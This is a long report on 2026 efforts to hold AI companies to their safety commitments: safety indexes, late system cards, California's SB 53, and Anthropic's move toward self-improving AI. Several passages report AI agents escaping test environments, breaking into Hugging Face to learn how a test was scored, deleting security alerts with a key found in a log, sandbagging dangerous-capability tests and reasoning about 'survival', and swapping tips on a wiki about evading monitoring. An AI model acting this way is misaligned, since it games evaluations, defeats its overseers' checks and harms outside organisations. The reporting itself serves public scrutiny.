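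The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build ever more powerful AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers relied mostly on what the companies had published, plus a survey that five of the nine completed.

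These grades give reporters a simple story and companies a competitor to beat. But the graders can assess only what they can see, and they have to decide how strict to be. Several of the index's reviewers are also prominent critics of the industry, so a C from them may reflect high standards as well as poor practice. This makes the ranking and its changes over time more informative than the grades themselves.

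### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known campaign over a missing report concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google described at its release as its most intelligent model.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Google released the model as "experimental", without a model card |
| April 3 | TechCrunch published Google's explanation that a card would come with the full launch |
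| April 16 | Google published a short card that said little about safety tests |
| April 28 | Google published a 17-page version with more safety results |
| June 17 | Google declared the model ready for general use |
| June 30 | PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office |
| August 29 | Sixty UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises |

Google said that an experimental release let it collect feedback before the real launch, and that it had already run safety tests. But within days of the release, it opened the model to everyone who used the free Gemini app. Calling the model experimental made little difference to the people using it, who had no safety report for the first 22 days and no detailed one for almost five weeks.

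The detailed version reported that the model had become significantly better at tasks such as hacking, though not enough to reach the level Google considered dangerous. It also mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

Reporters had asked about the missing card before Google published either version, so press attention may have sped up publication. The protest and the letter came too late to affect either version. PauseAI, which wants governments to halt development of the most powerful models, staged a mock trial of Google at its protest, and its British branch organised the lawmakers' letter. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for future reports, and to name the outsiders who tested each model.

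Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested the model. When Time magazine asked for details, Google named three other testers and acknowledged that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it. These details were new, and the campaign seems to have led Google to disclose them.

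The lawmakers' complaint about the delay was reasonable, but the Seoul text didn't clearly support it because the text set no deadline. Their case on outside testing was stronger, because Google had promised to explain how governments were involved, and for five months the public couldn't tell whether the British institute had seen the model.

Google reported much sooner on its next major model. Within days of releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on the tests its safety framework required. The campaign may have contributed to this, but new rules may have too. Google had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers that summer, and California had passed a law on safety reports in September.

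*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A promise to report on frontier models is hard to enforce when the company decides which models count. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies often published promised documents late or not at all, which she said showed that "voluntary commitments only go so far."

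### xAI's missed deadline

Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft safety framework in February 2025. It promised a final version by May 10, and The Midas Project pointed out that it missed that deadline too. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the draft covered only unspecified future models "not currently in development" and didn't explain how xAI would choose or carry out safeguards. SaferAI had rated the company's risk management "very weak".

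In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. On August 20 xAI published a finished framework, more than three months late, and a card for Grok 4, six weeks after the model's release. Critics had complained about both documents, but xAI was also facing new European rules, so it's hard to say what persuaded the company to publish.

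One rule in the framework was unusually easy to check. To guard against losing control of a model, xAI said it would deploy only models that lied less than half the time on MASK, a public test. The test first records what a model believes, then gives it a reason to say something else. Grok 4 passed, lying 43 percent of the time.

Campaigners had asked for a framework with clear limits, and xAI wrote one that its existing model already met. Grok scored 43 percent, and the limit was 50 percent. The test pushes models to lie, so the score doesn't mean that Grok lies that often in ordinary conversations, but the limit is so lenient that passing it gives little reassurance.

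### California makes the promises binding

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers also may not make misleading statements about whether they comply. According to the law firm O'Melveny, they must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. This could help with faults that outsiders can't see.

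The law lets companies decide most of what goes in their frameworks, and they can change the frameworks as long as they publish and explain the changes. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to another law firm, Steptoe. OpenAI takes in that much roughly every ten minutes, based on its late-2026 revenue of about $50 billion a year. The bad publicity from an official finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

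OpenAI had wanted an easier way to comply, and in an August 2025 letter it asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (OpenAI, 2025).

### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

The law's first public test came within weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which means it might remove obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI wasn't certain the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out.

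The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

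OpenAI replied that critics had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently over long periods. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

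If high cyber risk is enough to trigger the rule, OpenAI probably broke it. If the rule also requires long-range autonomy, whether OpenAI broke it depends on how well the company measured that autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work.

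In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". That doesn't prove the model had reached the level that would trigger the safeguards, but it is a reason to want a better test than a proxy. OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity in its framework before releasing a model whose safeguards depended on it.

In September The Midas Project made a simpler accusation. OpenAI had published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview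 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers.

Anyone can check this by opening the three cards. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but that might not be much of a defense, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. It had used that framework to rate GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, according to The Midas Project, so there was no obvious substitute for the missing tier for that risk.

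### The attorney general goes to court over something else

In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. It has since announced no SB 53 penalty against the company, which so far seems to have outlasted the complaint.

California took a much harder line after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on November 16. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. An OpenAI spokesperson said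 the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The Midas Project and the state both accused OpenAI of not following its own rules. The Midas Project's case rested only on a dispute about wording, while the state could point to a victim outside the company and had the power to demand documents.

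The break-in also changed OpenAI's public position on SB 53. In August the company asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

### More reports, weaker promises

More companies publish safety reports than in 2024, and some publish much more material. Anthropic says that it publishes a system card with each new model family and, every three to six months, a separate risk report that outsiders review. Anthropic released a model with a 212-page card on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thezvi writes that OpenAI provided far less text about its model. A longer card gives critics more to examine, although length is a poor measure of quality.

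Disclosure hasn't improved on every subject. Companies' average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which also covers subjects such as training data, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Many of the index's questions changed between those years, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much less companies disclosed.

In the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models approached dangerous levels. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic's decision set off a campaign of its own. The reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Every company scored lowest on preventing humanity from losing control of AI.

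OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025. It stopped testing new models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and said it would deal with that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. One safety researcher thought manipulation was too hard to test before release anyway, and some experts praised the new version for its clearer risk categories. But OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, which is when a public commitment would be most useful.

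Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers who let anyone download their models, and that "open, independently scrutinized models" are a check on a few companies privately deciding what is safe. Mistral has a point about scrutiny, because outsiders can test a downloaded model without asking the developer or accepting its safeguards. But Mistral can publish its own tests, and it can't recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

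Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said the index was already influencing discussions inside the companies and that hardly any had wanted to take part at first. But answering a survey is a very small concession. The companies have mostly kept their promise to publish reports, while weakening the more demanding promise to pause.

### Checking that the tests were sound

A campaigner can check in a minute whether a system card exists, and in an hour whether it covers what the company promised. Checking whether the tests were good takes much longer, and outsiders often can't do it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows why, even though it is fairly candid.

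OpenAI tested whether the model could carry out cyberattacks from start to finish in fifteen simulated networks. The model passed twelve, or 80 percent, compared with eight for the previous version. A pass required at least one success in sixteen attempts, so a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time on a given network would have a 56 percent chance of passing it (1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56). This rule is sensible for a danger test, because one success shows that the model can carry out the attack. But a reader who took 80 percent as the model's success rate could badly overestimate its reliability.

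The simulated networks were also easier than real ones. OpenAI acknowledged that they lacked the defenses and monitoring of a well-protected target, and had less of the clutter that makes it harder to find a way in. It concluded that doing well on all its cyber tests was necessary but not sufficient for a "high" rating.

An outside security company, Irregular, got less dramatic results. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86 percent of Irregular's network attack challenges. The previous Codex model solved 68 percent, and GPT-5.2, an older general-purpose model, solved 100 percent. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of a harder set of challenges that required planning an attack in several stages. Irregular ran the models with different software, which may explain part of the difference. Outsiders can't easily tell which tests better reflect the model's abilities, because OpenAI's simulated networks are private and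 the public version of the model is trained to refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI also chose its outside testers and summarized their findings itself in the card. This creates some of the same conflict of interest as a factory choosing its own inspector. But the summary included some unflattering findings, and OpenAI also disclosed troubling behavior from its own tests.

In one simulated attack, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many security alerts that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the attack. After OpenAI closed the loophole, the model kept trying similar methods without success. The exercise had instructed it to evade defenses, but the episode was still a public warning about how the company's models could behave in a test environment, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

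The AI safety group Apollo Research tested the model for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that the model rarely deceived its users or developers, but that when told to sabotage AI research, it did so better than any model Apollo had tested before. The model also sometimes deliberately gave poor answers to questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, a behavior called sandbagging. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding the restrictions that a high score might bring.

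Developers use low scores on tests of dangerous subjects as evidence that a model is safe to release. If a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately scores below its ability, its developer can publish every score accurately and on time and still underestimate the danger.

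## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI system had broken into part of its network. Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was. On July 21, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, without many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The models had got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to get a better score.

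Campaigners could not have prevented this, because until July only people working at OpenAI could have known that the tests were going wrong.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks with little human supervision. They were supposed to work separately and, in many of the tests, offline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes two occasions when staff saw that they weren't. In late May a team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using the message board during a hacking test. The staff on call let the test continue.

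In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The company repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that the leaders who handled that incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The failure was therefore hidden from some of the people best placed to stop the tests, although other employees had known about the message board for almost six weeks.

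The break-in lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face detected it, shut the agents out and told law enforcement, then described the attack publicly in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 OpenAI received an alarm about suspicious activity in its own network. While investigating, it found login credentials for Hugging Face. On July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

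Hugging Face therefore spoke first. Nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI learned what its agents had done. It went public about a day later, which is quick, but silence would have been risky by then because Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and might well have identified the company themselves.

OpenAI doesn't hide every such failure. On July 20, it had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

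Hugging Face was also unusually well equipped to detect and investigate a break-in. It used AI tools to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. A small business might not have noticed the break-in, or might have blamed an ordinary hacker.

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode on August 26. In the one for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, it wrote only that they "could have". The first wording comes much closer to admitting fault, which may matter in court.

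### Reporters, petitioners and attorneys general

Reporters were among the first to press OpenAI for answers. Fortune (2026) reported that within three days of the company's disclosure, they had questioned its president, Greg Brockman, who said OpenAI was still investigating. It reported that other AI executives were also demanding more details by then.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but didn't say when. On July 24, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't noticed until after Hugging Face had contained the attack and alerted the FBI. A spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify any. A month later, the dates in OpenAI's technical report confirmed the story's main point.

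Hugging Face published much more about the break-in than OpenAI did, which made OpenAI look secretive. Forlini (2026) drew that contrast on July 29 in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he had personally asked OpenAI to release edited records of what the agents did, according to Fortune (2026).

The petitions went to governments. *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), organised by WeMove Europe and PauseAI, opens with a similar incident at Meta and asks the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause on dangerous AI systems. In the United States, Fight for the Future's *Tell Lawmakers* calls for an investigation of the big AI companies. OpenAI could ignore both petitions unless officials acted. AI safety experts also signed a public letter calling on countries to coordinate the pace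 of AI development.

On August 3, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, wrote to Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to keep all relevant records, protect whistleblowers, and stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could do so "in a controlled and responsible way". OpenAI had blocked the test in question two weeks earlier, so the demand about records probably mattered more. The attorneys general warned that a court could punish the company for failing to preserve them.

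Alabama issued a subpoena on August 20, with a deadline of September 14. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that two of the subpoena's sixteen requests have no time limit and cover every other time an OpenAI model broke into a system or used exposed login details.

Reporters had helped shape these demands. In Reuters' July 24 story, anonymous sources described an agent that left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's controls. The 15 states quoted that passage in their letter, and within a month of the story Alabama had issued a legal demand for all of OpenAI's material about such notes.

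Alabama also asked OpenAI to name everyone who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. Those people could be valuable witnesses, and the states had already told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. But an employee who expects to be named for raising a concern might hesitate to raise one.

In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the break-in. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the draft to July 13, so the break-in helped them argue for the bill but didn't inspire it. The bill would also require companies to report certain serious incidents, but not those that happen during structured testing, as this one did.

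### What OpenAI changed, and when

Most of OpenAI's changes followed some form of outside pressure, but the order doesn't prove that the pressure caused them.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action | Outside pressure by then |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | Stopped the hacking test and restricted the test environment's internet access | None; the public didn't know OpenAI was involved |
| July 25 | Stopped all work with the research model mainly responsible | News coverage and demands for details |
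| July 29 | Announced an outside review by METR and Redwood Research | The same, plus Hugging Face's detailed report |
| August 7 | Slowed work on its next model, Astra | The attorneys general's letter |
| August 18 | Announced stricter safeguards and a two-week pause in some training | The attorneys general's letter |
| August 26 | Published its technical report | Alabama's subpoena |
| September 5 | Promised a framework for disclosing such incidents | News of a second incident, which OpenAI had kept quiet |

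Public pressure can't explain the changes on July 20. It also isn't needed to explain the Astra slowdown, although that came four days after the attorneys general's letter. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, so its own framework required the company to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra hadn't taken part in the break-in.

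It is harder to tell whether the incident led to the training pause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had restricted some research immediately after the incident, but didn't say when the two-week pause began. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later, it gave a more believable explanation, writing that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities.

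The new safeguards are expensive enough to be more than symbolic. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing it monitors, so a hypothetical test that used $1 million of computing would need about $200,000 more. Staff let the test continue on June 27, but when they receive a top-priority alarm now, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI follows this rule.

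OpenAI announced the finished Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after slowing work on it (Forlini, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Her approach is sensible, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging whether four weeks was enough. OpenAI did keep its largest planned training run on hold through at least August 26.

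The break-in and Astra's abilities most likely drove the technical changes. Reporters and officials probably had more influence on how much OpenAI told the public, though the company had promised on July 21 to share more once it finished investigating. Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing, which gave it a reason to reassure investors.

### An outside review on OpenAI's terms

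METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days between July 29 and August 16. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the review to events from June 26 through July 13 and excluded the warnings in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. The researchers could therefore study what the agents did, but not how well OpenAI had handled the incident.

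OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers wrote that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR acknowledged that it worried a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry affected its judgment calls about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that groups like METR depend on staying in a company's "good graces". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to a plane crash investigation in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage.

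The review was still useful because it showed that OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete at best. In July OpenAI had said that its agents attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's answers. After analyzing about 1,300 records of the agents' work, the researchers found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system.

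OpenAI published a technical report but not the instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge how far the wording of the task contributed to the break-in.

### The incident OpenAI kept quiet

In late August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the internet for signs of AI agents acting without permission. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. The agents had exchanged tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitoring. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported on September 4 that the activity began in May and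 that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks.

OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day but didn't say when it had learned of it. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. According to *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026), OpenAI also argued that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior, and it promised to publish a framework.

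The lack of a standard is a problem, but OpenAI didn't need one to answer a direct question. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

The wiki incident gives some idea of how OpenAI might have handled the break-in if Hugging Face had kept quiet. The comparison is rough, because filling a wiki with messages is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers. But the wiki's moderator had started deleting the pages in June, and the public heard nothing until outsiders went looking. Volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

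Nolan reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. OpenAI filed a report about the wiki, but the European Commission wouldn't say when it arrived, so the public can't tell whether it was on time. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that a deadline does nothing about an incident the company hasn't noticed.

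### Anthropic and Meta find break-ins too

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On July 30 it reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another party's system and blamed an outside testing company for setting up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

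Anthropic's numbers show why spot checks can miss such failures. If each of the three break-ins happened in a single run, someone reading 100 of the 141,000 runs at random would have had about a 0.2 percent chance of finding one. An even chance would have required reading about 29,000.

OpenAI's disclosure probably made it easier for the other two to speak. A company attracts less attention when it reports a break-in after a competitor has done so. Staying silent had also become riskier, because reporters were now looking for similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the office that monitors AI companies.

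## The campaign against self-improving AI at Anthropic

OpenAI's escaped test agents left traces on other people's servers, but when a company uses AI to build better AI, the work stays on its own computers. Customers see only the finished model and can't tell how much of it an earlier model designed or how much time that saved. Campaigners fear this process, known as recursive self-improvement, because each model could be harder to understand and control than the last. In 2026 they directed much of their anger at Anthropic, which has always described itself as safety-focused.

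Most of what the public knows about self-improving AI at Anthropic comes from the company. Fudan University summarized a company document reporting that, as of May 2026, Claude had written over 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's internal repositories, up from single digits before early 2025. Engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since a researcher who finishes a program in an hour may still wait days for the experiment to run. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Anthropic said in June that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, but that people were still better at choosing which experiments to run.

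In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's survey of how people inside the company used its models provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. The report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic hadn't published, so most readers couldn't check it.

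### A dropped pledge and a petition

Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, included a pledge to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The company removed that pledge when it revised the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would delay a model whose catastrophic risks it couldn't contain, but only while it was ahead of its competitors. The change probably got less attention because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was nearing a crisis that week.

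Protesters had been asking for a pause for some time. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office and delivered a letter asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. His protest inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to begin his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. These protests were small, as was the anti-AI march of early 2026, and they asked companies to give up their core business.

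The people building the models were harder to ignore. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The newsletter The AI Daily Brief says it circulated among staff at the leading labs. The signatories wanted government support for "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. This was a mild request, because they were asking governments for the means to slow down later, and no employer had to agree to anything.

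In September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Its title is so similar to the letter's that he had presumably read the letter. He warned that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", and called on the industry to slow down.

### What METR found and couldn't publish

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

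On November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

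The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other ways of analyzing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI (1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18).

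Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Campaigners will find that argument awkward to answer, because anyone who fears faster self-improvement should also want those methods kept secret. METR had at least secured the right to say when Anthropic redacted material and whether the findings depended on what it removed.

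The evaluators had also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Publicly, the company had written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two "plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

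Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough for the gap between 1.97 and 2 to matter. Still, the public wording made Anthropic sound surer than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

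### The share offering and the hunger strike

Anthropic disclosed more when it prepared to sell shares to the public, since a company that misleads investors about its risks can face lawsuits. In its filing, the company said Claude was writing over 90 percent of its code. It also warned that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met that definition, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

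Campaigners used these disclosures immediately. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a "competitive advantage". He and the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, signed a statement urging people to curb the company's political influence. Other signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, a co-founder of xAI and a co-founder of Hugging Face. Aguirre wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI at once and push for a law making its competitors stop too.

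Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On November 19, the first day of trading, more than 100 people gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety.

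Tegmark had asked investors to consider whether the returns were worth the risk to their families. Investors bought $81 billion worth of shares in the largest initial public offering on record.

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 23. He told supporters that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days without food (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast.

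Callender listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. Anthropic could meet two of them by itself:

- Put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, with an explanation of the risk and a link to the Hugging Face break-in.
- Halt all AI research and training, and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two countries.

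Governments could meet two of his other conditions for stopping, by ratifying a treaty that halted AI research or by using executive powers in California or Washington to stop AI self-improvement in the United States. Under his remaining conditions, he would stop if his health passed limits he had set, if he found a better use for his time, if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours.

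The warning label was a clever demand because anyone could check whether Anthropic had added it, and adding it would cost almost nothing. As TechSpot pointed out, Anthropic had already given investors a similar warning in its prospectus. However, a company may be much less willing to show one to every customer.

### What Anthropic announced on November 30

On November 30 Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. If Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, it would wait longer.

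Amodei also announced a trial rule on self-improvement. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. He asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

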